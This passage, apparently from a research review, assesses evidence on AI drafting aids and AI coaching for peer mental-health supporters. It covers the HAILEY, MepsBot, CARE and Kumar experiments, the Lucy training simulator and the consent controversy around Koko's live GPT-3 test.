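The analysis leaves out people who quit before finishing, so the two groups it compares are not quite the ones that random assignment created. This matters if the tool changed who stayed, for instance if weaker writers found the longer instructions tiresome and gave up. The uneven group sizes, 139 and 161, are not much evidence of this, since assigning 300 people by coin flip would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

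#### Who gained most

Sharma and colleagues emphasise that the tool helped most the people who struggled to write replies. Among the 91 participants who said that writing them was challenging or stressful, the average score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, an increase of 38.88%. Among those who had not found it hard, the scores were 1.79 and 1.60, an increase of 11.87%. Human raters saw little difference in the second group, preferring the assisted reply 44.6% of the time and the unassisted reply 41.5%.

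Participants reported whether they found the task challenging only after finishing it, when HAILEY could already have affected their answers. A hesitant writer, for example, might report difficulty without HAILEY but not with it, because the tool keeps supplying sentences. If so, the people who reported difficulty in each group are different kinds of people, and random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

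The researchers have better evidence for the same idea, based on answers that participants gave before the task and that HAILEY could not have influenced. Among the 95 participants who said they had no experience of online peer support, scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY, compared with 12.5% higher among those with experience. The researchers ran this comparison after the fact, so it needs repeating, but it makes sense that beginners would gain more than people who already know what to write.

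The link between using the AI more and scoring higher is much weaker evidence. People who never consulted HAILEY averaged only 1.13, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that consulting it could have helped them. But the group with no access to the tool averaged 1.48. Neither group received any suggestions, so something else must explain most of the gap. The most likely explanation is that people who ignored the tool put less effort into the task, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility in their methods.

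A fairer way to estimate the effect on users is to take the difference between the two randomly assigned groups and adjust it for the people who never asked for help. If the offer made no difference to those 26, the gain among the other 113 was about 0.36 points:

$$\frac{0.29}{113/139} \approx 0.36$$

This is still a modest gain.

#### Whether ordinary use would help more or less

Sharma and colleagues think their estimate is conservative. Both groups had training that volunteers on such platforms rarely get, and the study may have attracted people who care more than most about supporting others. An average TalkLife user would have more room to improve.

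Participants without AI scored 0.37 points higher than the people who had originally answered the same posts on TalkLife, a larger gap than the 0.29 points that HAILEY added. Some of the gap reflects who volunteered, and some may come from a short lesson and a clear request to write with empathy. A platform could try those cheaper measures before it installs a language model. An ordinary user who has had no lesson and isn't taking part in a study might also ignore the tool.

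Some participants pointed out that seekers don't always need more empathy and may want practical steps. The researchers reply that empathy is a foundation for every kind of mental health support, but accept that seekers sometimes also need other help, such as problem solving. For the man who lost his job, acknowledging how exhausting it must be to pretend may be a good start, but he still has to decide what to tell his wife.

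The most serious limit is that the seekers never saw the new replies to their posts, some of which were nine years old. Sharma and colleagues tried to partly make up for this by choosing raters from TalkLife, who may seek support there themselves. Such raters are better judges than random members of the public, but they were still reading about someone else's problem, and they compared two replies side by side for thirty posts in a row.

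### Showing a score instead of a suggestion

HAILEY supplies sentences, but Sharma and colleagues also tested a lighter form of help that gives supporters feedback and leaves the writing to them, which seems better for keeping messages personal. The extra group of 30 people could ask for their draft's score on each of the three empathy components.

People who could see the classifier's score reached the highest average in the study, 2.24, compared with 1.77 for people who used HAILEY. Human raters, however, preferred the replies written with HAILEY 47.84% of the time and those written with scores 37.94% of the time. The researchers attribute this to people concentrating on raising the score they could see.

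The group was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the disagreement matters for any platform that wants to measure its volunteers with an empathy classifier. The score becomes a worse measure of what people write once they can see it, and the same could happen if a platform ranked volunteers by it.

A test of an earlier tool, MepsBot, shows in more detail how scoring a draft differs from offering material for it. *Exploring the Effects of Technological Writing Assistance for Support Providers* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, which involved 30 university students in Hong Kong, all with at least moderate symptoms of depression on a screening questionnaire. Each student wrote a comment on each of three posts by postgraduates with real problems, such as failing doctoral research. MepsBot appeared only after the student had written a draft and clicked "Preview".

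Students used one of two versions of MepsBot, neither of which wrote anything for them. For half of the students, it rated the draft low, medium or high on informational support, such as advice, and emotional support, such as encouragement. It then suggested one improvement, for example using more positive words. The other half saw up to 18 well-rated Reddit comments that resembled their draft, with useful words highlighted.

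Both versions made students feel better about their comments. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence in the comment's emotional support rose from 4.33 to 5.11, and confidence in its informational support rose from 4.42 to 5.11. Students who received ratings were more confident at the end than students who saw examples, but they changed much less:

| | Ratings of the draft | Example comments |
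|---|---|---|
| Comments that students revised, out of 45 | 16 | 36 |
| Sentences changed | 39 | 74 |
| Average length before and after, in words | 113.6 → 117.9 | 84.3 → 104.0 |
| Comments rated high for emotional support | 36 → 42 | 30 → 37 |

Much of the confidence seems to have come from praise. MepsBot gave 42 of the 45 first drafts in the ratings group a high mark for informational support, and seven students said they submitted theirs unchanged because their scores were good. The praise was not very reliable, since the classifiers agreed with human labels only 64% of the time for informational support and 68% for emotional support, and comment length affected their ratings most. This is a good reason to be cautious about HAILEY's 70% confidence figure too, because a tool can make supporters feel more capable without making their replies much better.

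Students who saw example comments made more real revisions but also had more worries. Eleven of the 15 thought the examples might contain misleading content, and eight feared that widespread use would make comments insincere or make it unclear who had written them. One student in the ratings group predicted that people would add unnecessary material to get a high score, and something close to this seems to have happened later among the 30 people in the HAILEY study.

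The MepsBot study's before-and-after design can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of stopping to reread a draft. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a version that only inserts a pause. They included three real seekers and checked on them daily for safety, but measured the students' opinions and the text of the comments, not how the seekers felt about the comments.

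### Newer models and the missing test

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given peer supporters live help from a current model and measured how seekers responded. A systematic review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, lists ten studies in which models delivered, simulated or evaluated support, but none tests live writing help for peer supporters. The closest one examines AI feedback on role-play for suicide prevention training.

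Recent studies of live help mostly examine how people use it. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, all 12 supporters received suggestions, so the study had no unassisted group for comparison. In the user study for *PeerPen*, AI help eased some of the mental and emotional burden of writing a reply for the 15 participants, who still wanted to decide for themselves what to say. Neither study shows how much the help improves a reply.

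*CAIA in Practice* (2026) reports a larger field test in Germany with 34 professional counsellors. Of these, 23 were experienced and came from family and addiction services, and 11 had just finished a course in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played the clients, each writing to two or three counsellors at once. This is more realistic than answering isolated old posts, since the conversations could develop. But the test was about which functions counsellors would use, and professionals are better able than volunteers to reject a poor suggestion.

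In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people receiving support talked with either a human or an AI and immediately afterwards rated the support, the advice and their own mood. The study did not test assisted supporters, but a trial of writing help could ask the same questions of people whose supporter either had the tool or did not.

*Empathy on Demand* (2026) suggests how much more a newer model might contribute. In this study of support after verbal harassment, people who read replies from a language model reported feeling more heard (an average rating of 5.43) than people who read replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). They also felt more able to cope (5.45) than people who read replies from non-experts (3.96). The gap in feeling heard between the model and non-experts was 0.66 standard deviations, compared with HAILEY's 0.24 on its own measure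 of empathy.

These two effects measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, if a current model writes replies that recipients rate this highly, its suggestions would probably improve a volunteer's reply more than PARTNER's did. A supporter who follows such suggestions closely would have less influence on the reply, and messages might become more alike. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports this similarity in replies that models wrote alone. Supporters using HAILEY often reworded or ignored its suggestions, but it is unclear how many would still do so if the suggestions were better than anything they could write themselves.

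## Experiments on practice and coaching before real conversations

When supporters use AI only for training, they can't copy its suggestions in real conversations. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) and *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) report randomised experiments on this kind of training. Both found that AI feedback improved how people answered simulated seekers. Participants answered these seekers within minutes of the feedback, so it is unclear whether the gains last or benefit real people in distress.

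### How a training session works

CARE, the system that Louie and colleagues built, combines a simulated seeker with automated feedback:

1. The supporter chooses a simulated seeker and reads a line about them, such as "Young adult with family issues: low mood and self-esteem". She has to find out the rest by asking.
2. She writes a message, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answers in character. Experienced counsellors supplied the scenarios and rules of behaviour, for example that the seeker should react to encouragement with hesitation.
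3. Once she has sent a message, she can open feedback on it, with an alternative reply where one is needed, from the model that Chaszczewicz and colleagues trained.
4. She uses the advice in her next message, or reads all the feedback at the end.

Unlike HAILEY's users, the supporter has to commit to her own wording before she sees an alternative. Her later replies to real people contain no machine-written text to disclose, though she may still use phrases she picked up in training, as people also do with human trainers. Among people who had an AI coach in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 1.3% of later conversations contained a full phrase that the coach had recommended, and 26% contained at least three consecutive words from one, such as "it sounds like".

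### Practice with and without feedback

Louie and colleagues tested CARE with 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain. Most had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling, and all had less than a year of counselling experience. Over a 75-minute video call, each person had a ten-minute chat with one simulated seeker, practised for 20 minutes with another, and then had a ten-minute chat with a third. The researchers randomly chose who would receive feedback during the practice, and nobody received any during the final chat.

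Classifiers then measured the share of each person's messages that made strong use of empathy, questions or reflections, which restate what the seeker has expressed. Another classifier identified poor suggestions, such as advice given too early. The table shows the change from the first chat to the last in percentage points, followed in brackets by Cohen's d, which expresses the same change in standard deviations.

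| Share of messages containing | Practice only | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The experiment provides good evidence that feedback affects empathy, but much weaker evidence that it affects the other skills. Louie and colleagues emphasise that reflections and questions improved with feedback but not without it. However, the changes in these skills did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. The gains within the feedback group are also uncertain, because neither remains significant at the 5% level if the paper's correction for testing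 many outcomes is applied to all 21 planned comparisons. It is therefore too early to say, as the researchers do, that these effects are comparable to those of human supervision.

The scoring has a common weakness, because the researchers trained the classifiers and the feedback model on the same expert-annotated conversations. People who followed the feedback were therefore learning to meet the standard that the classifiers would apply. As a check, three experienced clinicians rated 370 messages, and the classifiers agreed with them only moderately, especially on reflections.

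Feedback can also mislead or discourage learners. One participant with experience in substance use work disagreed when CARE kept suggesting more empathy towards a father with a drug problem, because they would have been calling child protection services. Counting empathic messages would not reveal that mistake. Another participant received suggestions on six of seven messages and felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI. A volunteer who feels this way might quit before the training helps.

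### Why practice alone might fail

Without feedback, people practicing with a simulated seeker can learn only from its reactions. CARE's simulated seekers resisted advice, and participants learned to give fewer poor suggestions whether or not they received feedback. But the seekers did not react differently to empathic and unempathic messages, so participants without feedback had no sign that empathy mattered.

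People in the practice-only group also kept trying to solve the seeker's problem. One did not want to leave the seeker "with nothing, and nowhere to go". Others admitted repeatedly rephrasing the same solution to persuade the seeker, which might make a real person stop replying. Afterwards, 48% of the group said they had used suggestions successfully, compared with 14% of the people who received feedback.

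Practice can also make people more confident without making them better. The practice-only group's confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but their measured empathy fell. Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In their study, 87% of people said after their conversations that they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding, but an AI judge's ratings agreed in only 9% of cases. If supporters can't tell when they are doing badly, more practice may only make their habits harder to change.

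The experiment by Louie and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that practice alone is "potentially harmful" for empathy. Everyone met the same three simulated seekers in the same order, and the researchers acknowledge that the last one was less open about emotions, which led people to ask for information instead of responding to feelings. Empathy scores might have fallen even without practice, and there was no group without practice to rule this out. The evidence that feedback helps is stronger, because the groups with and without feedback faced the same seeker at the end.

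### A larger test of AI coaching

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues is ten times larger and suggests that practice alone has little effect, good or bad. The 968 participants were members of the public, not peer supporters, and roughly represented the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each had three four-minute conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone with a problem such as losing a job or having a parent with cancer. The researchers randomized the order of the problems.

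Between conversations, one group received nothing, one watched two short videos by a human communication coach, one received written feedback from an AI coach, and one received both. The feedback averaged 122 words, and people could ask follow-up questions.

GPT-4o scored each conversation by adding points for encouraging the seeker to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding. It subtracted points for giving unrequested advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation towards oneself. The researchers also counted how many people changed by more than measurement error could explain.

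| | No coaching | Videos | AI coach | AI coach and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on overall score, in standard deviations | comparison group | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| People who clearly improved | 2.9% | 9.0% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| People who clearly got worse | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the group without coaching, almost nobody clearly changed, so the sharp drop in empathy that Louie and colleagues saw may be due more to their final simulated seeker than to practice itself. The two experiments are not fully comparable, though, because CARE's practice session lasted 20 minutes and its simulated seekers were harder to help.

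An effect of almost one standard deviation is large for a session of about 20 minutes. Still, nearly four in five people with an AI coach did not clearly improve. Some may have improved too little for the researchers to detect in such short conversations.

The videos lasted 92 seconds in total and reduced advice-giving about as much as the AI coach did. A platform with little money could reasonably start with the videos, although the coach did more to increase validation, understanding and follow-up questions.

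GPT-4o played the seeker, gave the feedback and scored the results, so people may have learned partly how to get high scores from GPT-4o. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 other people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. These raters chose the conversation with the higher GPT-4o score 93% of the time when the scores were ten points apart, but their choices were close to chance when the gap was one point.

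The AI coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. The researchers say an observer would prefer the conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but this seems too high. Their statistical model predicts 51% for a one-point gap and 65% for a five-point gap, so a 2.9-point gap would give about 58%. That is much less impressive than the effect on the score, though some people would still notice the improvement.

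Coaching did not make people's messages much more alike. The researchers compared each message with the most similar message by another participant and gave it a higher novelty score the less alike the two were. People with an AI coach scored about the same as people without one, and people who also watched the videos scored slightly lower by the last conversation. When four AI models took the supporter's role, their average novelty scores were 0.18 to 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for randomly selected human conversations. Coaching therefore has an advantage over letting a model write the replies, because seekers dislike messages that feel generic.

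The scoring fits peer support less well in one respect, because GPT-4o deducted points when people turned the conversation towards themselves. The coach also discouraged this. The classifier behind HAILEY, in contrast, gives credit for describing a similar experience. When supporters share their own experience, it can take attention away from the seeker, but it can also be the reason someone wanted to talk to a peer. A coach that discourages it too broadly could make supporters less useful as peers, even if more polished.

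### Whether the skill remains when the help is gone

Help that improves a supporter's messages may not improve their own ability. Sharma et al. tested HAILEY's users only while they had the tool, so they did not measure what the 70% who said they felt more confident could do without it. Louie et al. and Kumar et al. removed the AI help before testing people, so their results are better evidence of learning.

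Supporters are more likely to become dependent on suggestions during practice than on feedback afterwards. Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Helping the Helper*, studied a different, earlier system also named CARE. It showed up to three possible replies before the supporter had written anything, each labelled with a counselling strategy, such as an open question. The strategies came from motivational interviewing, a way of helping people work through mixed feelings about change.

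The team recruited 15 volunteers from 7 Cups, whose experience ranged from five days to eight years. Each had two practice chats with a researcher who played the seeker from a flexible script, once with the tool and once without it, in random order. When suggestions were visible, the volunteers clicked on one before 75 of their 199 messages and sent 45 of those 75 suggestions unchanged. Their median message length was 77 characters with the tool and 61 without it.

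Twelve of the 15 volunteers liked being reminded of counselling strategies, and eight said the tool made them more confident, but about half said it disrupted their thinking. Hsu and colleagues did not measure whether the tool improved the messages or test the volunteers' skill afterwards, so the study shows that volunteers would use such a tool but not whether they would learn from it.

Some of their comments suggest they might not. One said they glanced at the suggestions and clicked if they matched what they were going to type, calling this "a time saver". Another said that without the tool, "I have to work a little harder". Saving time makes sense in a busy live chat, but a volunteer who skips the writing during practice loses much of the benefit of practicing.

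Hsu and colleagues expect volunteers to need the tool less as they gain experience. One participant reported relying on the suggestions at first and then growing comfortable without them, but this impression came from a single chat. The researchers recognise that volunteers could instead come to depend on the tool, so they recommend warnings and features that make people think before accepting a suggestion.

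| Study | AI help during the final test | Time since the help | Who played the seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | No separate test of skill | Not applicable | A researcher |
| Louie and colleagues | None | Minutes | GPT-4o |
| Kumar and colleagues | None | Minutes | GPT-4o |

Coaching therefore seems to improve supporters' own skills somewhat, at least for a few minutes. But someone can follow advice they have just read and forget it by the following week. Louie and colleagues recommend studies that last several weeks, such as over a training course.

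The researchers also report that participants felt less secure once the feedback was gone, a mild sign of psychological dependence, though the group's measured empathy did not fall. They gave feedback only after each message partly because earlier research, mostly in education, had found that live suggestions can encourage over-reliance and that learning sometimes suffers when AI help ends.

None of these three experiments withdrew help gradually. A trial could give some volunteers feedback on every message at first, then only after each conversation, and then only occasionally. Other volunteers would keep full feedback or lose it all at once. A month later, all the volunteers would answer new seekers without help. This would show whether gradual withdrawal prevents dependence or only delays when volunteers have to manage alone.

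### What volunteers learn from real conversations

In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) examined whether experience teaches every volunteer at Crisis Text Line well enough, which would reduce platforms' need for simulated practice. The researchers, from Cornell University and Crisis Text Line itself, used more than 1.5 million conversations from 2015 to 2020. They did not test an AI training tool, but they studied conversations with real texters and followed volunteers for much longer than the training experiments did.

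They focused on counsellors with at least 125 conversations, who had been on the service for an average of 20 months, and compared each one's first 50 conversations with their latest 50. A language model rated how well each conversation ended on a scale from 1 to 5. An ending counted as bad if the texter left abruptly and good if the texter felt calmer and supported. Crisis Text Line assigns texters to counsellors at random, so no counsellors were systematically given easier cases.

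Conversations ended better on average as counsellors gained experience, but 36% of counsellors did not improve. Some of them may have started with little room to improve, and average ratings over 50 conversations are somewhat noisy. Even so, experience alone clearly doesn't reliably make counsellors better. The figure also excludes the majority of counsellors, who quit before reaching 125 conversations.

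The team then looked for early signs of who would improve. They trained a model to estimate, after every message, how likely the texter was to leave abruptly. For a counsellor's message $k$, the change in that risk is

$$RD_k = P(\text{leaves} \mid u_1,\dots,u_{k+1}) - P(\text{leaves} \mid u_1,\dots,u_{k-1})$$

where $u_1$ is the first message, $u_2$ the second, and so on. If the risk was 30% before the counsellor's message and 55% after the texter's answer to it, then $RD_k$ is 0.25. In conversations that ended badly, the researchers called the moment with the largest increase a downturn.

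For each downturn, the software finds a later conversation in which a texter wrote something similar to the same counsellor. A language model summarises how the counsellor's responses changed. In one paraphrased example, a texter had wanted to die for a week. The counsellor called them "brave for being so open" and asked for their first name, and the texter later left abruptly. The counsellor answered a similar message in a later conversation by offering support and asking what had happened recently. The earlier reply resembles the line about bravery that one texter in Oregon remembered as a sign that nobody had really read her message.

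Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on counsellors from the quarter who improved most and the quarter who improved least, matched on how well they had started. The software predicted each counsellor's group from only their first 50 conversations with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only the counsellors' messages from downturns reached 60.3%, so the summaries of how counsellors changed added little.

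The software's predictions are too inaccurate for decisions about individual volunteers. The reported figures imply that it would miss about 42% of the counsellors who failed to improve and wrongly flag about 34% of those who did. It would probably do worse in practice, because the test left out the middle half of counsellors, who are harder to classify. The researchers describe the work as a demonstration of feasibility and say it needs more testing before it could guide training.

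Looking for downturns may be more useful than the prediction. A trainer could build a simulated seeker around the moments that a particular volunteer handles badly, so that the volunteer can try again without putting anyone at risk. A separate trial would need to test whether this works better than ordinary practice.

### A training simulator in service

Fireside Project, an American non-profit, runs a phone line for people having difficult experiences with psychedelic drugs. It has begun training volunteers with Lucy, an AI that speaks like a distressed caller. Gazetteer SF's *This is your bot on drugs* describes a 15-minute practice call in which Lucy played a man who had taken five grams of mushrooms and gradually talked about his distant mother. The reporter found the slurring, hesitation and fear convincing. But Lucy pronounced full stops as "dot" and sometimes spoke its hidden instructions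 aloud, such as "fear: three".

Fireside built Lucy from real calls. It says about 7,000 callers agreed to let it use the anonymised content of their conversations. Its founder, Joshua White, describes "a transparent multi-step consent and opt-out process" and says Fireside distorts the voices beyond recognition while keeping their emotion and tone. Training on real calls probably makes the practice more realistic, but it puts callers' privacy at risk even though Lucy never talks to them, because someone could still recognise a caller's story after the voice is distorted.

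The timing of the request also matters, because someone in the middle of a frightening drug experience may not be able to weigh whether to let their words be used. Asking again after they had recovered would make their agreement more meaningful. White does not say when callers were asked. CARE's developers had counsellors write the scenarios instead of using recordings, though at least one counsellor drew on experience with clients.

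White says that Lucy exists to train volunteers and that callers need a human. He compares it to a flight simulator, which fits its purpose, but flight simulators have a long record of testing. Gazetteer SF reports only opinions in support of Lucy. A volunteer who calls herself "very AI-hesitant" sees potential in it. A research physician who had not yet tried it also sees potential, but thinks trainees will still need experience with real people. Fireside could test whether Lucy helps by giving only some new volunteers access at first, then comparing how the two groups' callers felt after real calls.

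## Koko's test of GPT-3 drafts on a live platform

In October 2022, Koko let volunteers on its live peer support service send people in distress replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. No one in real distress received AI-written text in the HAILEY trial or the training experiments, so Koko's test could have filled the biggest gap in the evidence. It did little to do so because Koko does not appear to have published any results beyond a few figures that its co-founder, Rob Morris, posted on Twitter. The test became known mostly for a dispute about consent and for a finding about users that Morris says he never meant to report.

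### How a draft reached the seeker

Koko's bot on the chat platform Discord passed messages between two people who stayed anonymous to each other. When Vice's journalists tried the service for *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), the bot asked them to choose a topic such as work or family, write down the problem and mark their most negative thought about it. It then sent what they wrote to another user. While they waited for an answer, the bot asked them to help someone else, so the same person could both seek and give support within a few minutes.

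Koko's ordinary messages contained some ready-made text. To answer another user, the journalists had to pick one of four openings, including "Sorry to hear this :(" and "I've been there", and add a few sentences of their own. If Koko used the same openings in October, it compared GPT-3's drafts with messages that were partly templates. Like an AI draft, a template can lead a supporter to claim an experience she never had.

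During the test, supporters had another option:

1. The supporter read the seeker's post and could ask for a reply from GPT-3 instead of writing one.
2. GPT-3 wrote a complete reply within seconds.
3. The supporter edited the draft, sent it as it was or rejected it.
4. If she used it, the seeker received the message with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, and Koko ended it after a few days, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Morris did not specify whether all 4,000 people were seekers, or how many of the messages still contained GPT-3's words when supporters sent them. If all were seekers, each received seven or eight messages on average.

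### What Morris reported and then corrected

Morris announced the test on 6 January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. He reported that messages composed by AI and supervised by humans received significantly higher ratings than messages people wrote on their own (p < .001). Response times fell by 50%, to "well under a minute".

The p-value means that a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times if the two kinds of message were really equally good. It doesn't show how large the gap was. With $n$ rated messages in each group, the smallest difference that reaches p < .001 is roughly

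$$d = 3.29\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is measured in standard deviations. If each group had 30,000 ratings, a difference of 0.03 would be enough, about a ninth of the difference HAILEY made to its own empathy score. The real gap may have been much larger, but Morris gave no averages. The formula also treats every rating as independent, which is unlikely if the same people rated several messages.

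The fall in response times is also hard to interpret, because Morris did not say what Koko was timing. If Koko timed how long supporters took to reply, the drafts saved them real effort, but left them little time to read the post, check the draft and change it. Seekers would gain little from hearing back half a minute sooner. They would gain more if drafts led volunteers to answer posts that would otherwise get no reply, but Morris gave no figure for that.

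Morris then explained why Koko had removed the feature: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." He wrote that machines have no lived experience and make no real effort, so their sympathy feels empty. He compared receiving it to getting an e-card instead of a card that someone went out to buy and post. He thought machines could probably overcome this, especially by building rapport with a person over time.

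Many readers took "people" to mean Koko's users, which would mean Koko had hidden the AI's role and revealed it later. This reading explains much of the anger that followed. Morris told Gizmodo that he had meant himself and his team. He said users knew about the AI throughout, because Koko explained it when they joined and labelled the messages. He told Vice that users rated the co-written messages more highly, but that over time he began to recognise the drafts that supporters had barely edited. In a statement to Insider, quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2023), he said Koko removed the option after realising that it "felt like an inauthentic experience".

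The correction fits the rest of Morris's thread, which gives no ratings from before and after users learned about the AI and dwells on how machine empathy felt to him. But it served his interests, and his original sentence does sound like a statement about users. Morris also wrote in Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) that recipients saw that the bot was involved every time a supporter used GPT-3. This is Koko's own account, and no one seems to have checked it independently.

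### Why the test does not show that users rejected AI help

Some later accounts still present the test as evidence that people dislike AI-assisted support once they know about it. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that users disliked the responses once they knew AI had generated them. According to *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy*, users stopped rating the messages highly when they learned that AI had helped write them.

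Koko's test doesn't support the popular claim that users turned against the AI-assisted messages. If Morris's correction is accurate, seekers rated these messages higher, and the messages were labeled as written with the bot's help. This is weak evidence that people accept disclosed AI help, since some seekers may not have noticed or understood the label. If the correction is wrong and users did turn against the messages, Koko still hasn't published any ratings that show it.

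Morris himself was the one who disliked the drafts. He found them well written but formulaic, and his opinion deserves some weight because he had read many of them. But he did not judge them blind. He told Gizmodo that messages felt better when he "could sense they were more human-written", so his guess about who wrote a message may have affected how much he liked it.

Morris had probably also read far more messages than any one seeker. A seeker who gets two or three AI-drafted replies may find each comforting, and notice that they sound alike only after twenty. A test lasting a few days would probably miss this. His reaction is therefore a reasonable warning about long-term use, but poor evidence about how a label affects the person who receives a message. Experiments that show people the same words with different labels are a much better test of that effect.

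### What is missing from the results

Several gaps make it impossible to tell how much the drafts helped:

- **Random assignment.** Supporters chose whether to use a draft. Those who did may have been more conscientious than others, or may have used drafts mainly for posts that were easy to answer. Either could have raised the ratings.
- **The amount of editing.** Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, points out that Morris did not report how many drafts supporters changed significantly. If they sent most drafts untouched, the test mainly compared GPT-3 with volunteers, and shows little about the two working together.
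- **The ratings themselves.** Morris did not publish the scale, the averages or the share of seekers who gave a rating. Seekers whom a reply upset may simply have left.
- **Outcomes for seekers.** There are no figures on whether seekers felt less distressed the next day or later. Grohol also doubts that Koko measured harm. A careful test would have counted the dangerous drafts and how many of them supporters caught.

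Koko had already been involved in more rigorous research, through Morris's work with two Harvard psychologists. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* randomly assigned Koko users to different versions of a tool meant to get more people to use crisis services. Koko could have offered the draft button to a randomly chosen half of its supporters and compared all the replies from each half. The comparison would then not have depended on which supporters chose to use the drafts, and the labels could have stayed the same.

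### The dispute over consent

Morris described the feature as "opt-in", but only supporters could opt in. He told Vice that seekers could choose whether to read a labelled message. A seeker who chose not to would have gone without a reply she had asked for, and Morris did not describe any way to request one written by a person alone. Skipping the message also would not have kept her post from the AI. GPT-3 needs the post to draft a fitting reply, so it had already processed her words before she saw the label.

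Grohol, a psychologist, called the label cryptic and asked how anyone was supposed to opt out of such "collaboration". Morris replied to similar criticism that users dealt with the bot all the time and had learned about the idea when they joined. That familiarity may have made the label harder to understand, because Koko's bot already asked the questions and delivered the messages. The man who lost his job could reasonably have assumed that it had only passed on a volunteer's reply. In its introduction on Discord, Koko also promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you". Koko could have made the label clearer by stating that AI wrote the first draft and a volunteer decided to send it.

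Even a clear label would not have been informed consent, because it wouldn't have told users about the risks or that they were part of an experiment. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose" what they are doing. He said people seeking support are vulnerable, and that nobody had tested such models for health care. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the test highly unethical if people had not known about it. He wanted clear consent, review by an independent committee and a notice that the technology was experimental. Most of Koko's users are adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), and their age adds to the concern.

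No IRB reviewed the test. Morris argued that it was not a university study and would have been exempt even if it had been one. He told Vice that the test added no risk, involved no deception and collected no names, email addresses or similar identifiers. He also said that everyone who uses the service agrees to Koko's conditions. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris also justified the lack of review by saying he did not plan to publish the results.

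The critics' legal case was weaker than their ethical one. Gizmodo and Edwards both corrected early claims that such an experiment was illegal without informed consent. The rule Edwards had cited applies only to federal research projects, and Gizmodo concluded that Koko had not needed IRB approval.

Morris's ethical defence is less convincing. Not publishing the results doesn't protect a seeker from a bad reply. Before the test, Koko also couldn't know that the drafts added no risk. An IRB ruled the HAILEY trial exempt, and no seeker received the replies written in it. Koko decided for itself that its test would be exempt, although it sent replies to people who were in distress at the time.

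The best argument for Koko is that its ordinary service was not especially safe either. Untrained volunteers already answered one another, and no professional checked each reply. When journalists tried the service in early 2023 and asked about a partner who didn't communicate, they were told to dump him. A GPT-3 draft could easily have been better. This is a good reason to run such a test, but it doesn't explain why Koko couldn't ask seekers first.

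Koko relied on its supporters to catch bad drafts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked in Vice who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was pushing that responsibility onto its community. Her concern is reasonable, because a supporter on Koko might be a teenager who had asked for help minutes earlier. She could reject a draft that sounded wrong, but she might not recognise dangerous advice if it was kindly worded.

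Koko responded to the criticism by writing that its clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval", but it did not commit to outside review. Grohol argued that Koko should have involved the board before the test. He also suspected that Koko had recruited most of the board's members because their names made it look good, and he questioned whether they met at all. He saw the test as a repeat of a mistake from 2017, when Koko released its bot on two Reddit forums without warning and angry users soon drove it out.

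Morris told Gizmodo that he had posted the thread to be transparent, but that he should not have discussed the issue on Twitter. The backlash could well lead other companies to keep quiet. Torous complained that failed experiments in digital mental health already tend to go unpublished, so nobody else can learn from them. Morris was more open than a company that says nothing, but he shared two results without the underlying data, which gave other platforms little to learn from.

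### The crisis-resource experiment

Koko had also run an experiment in August and September 2022 on young people at risk of harming themselves. It is easy to confuse with the GPT-3 test, but it did not involve AI drafts or peer supporters. It drew criticism in March 2023, in reports such as Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023). Morris co-authored the resulting paper, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues' *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (2023).

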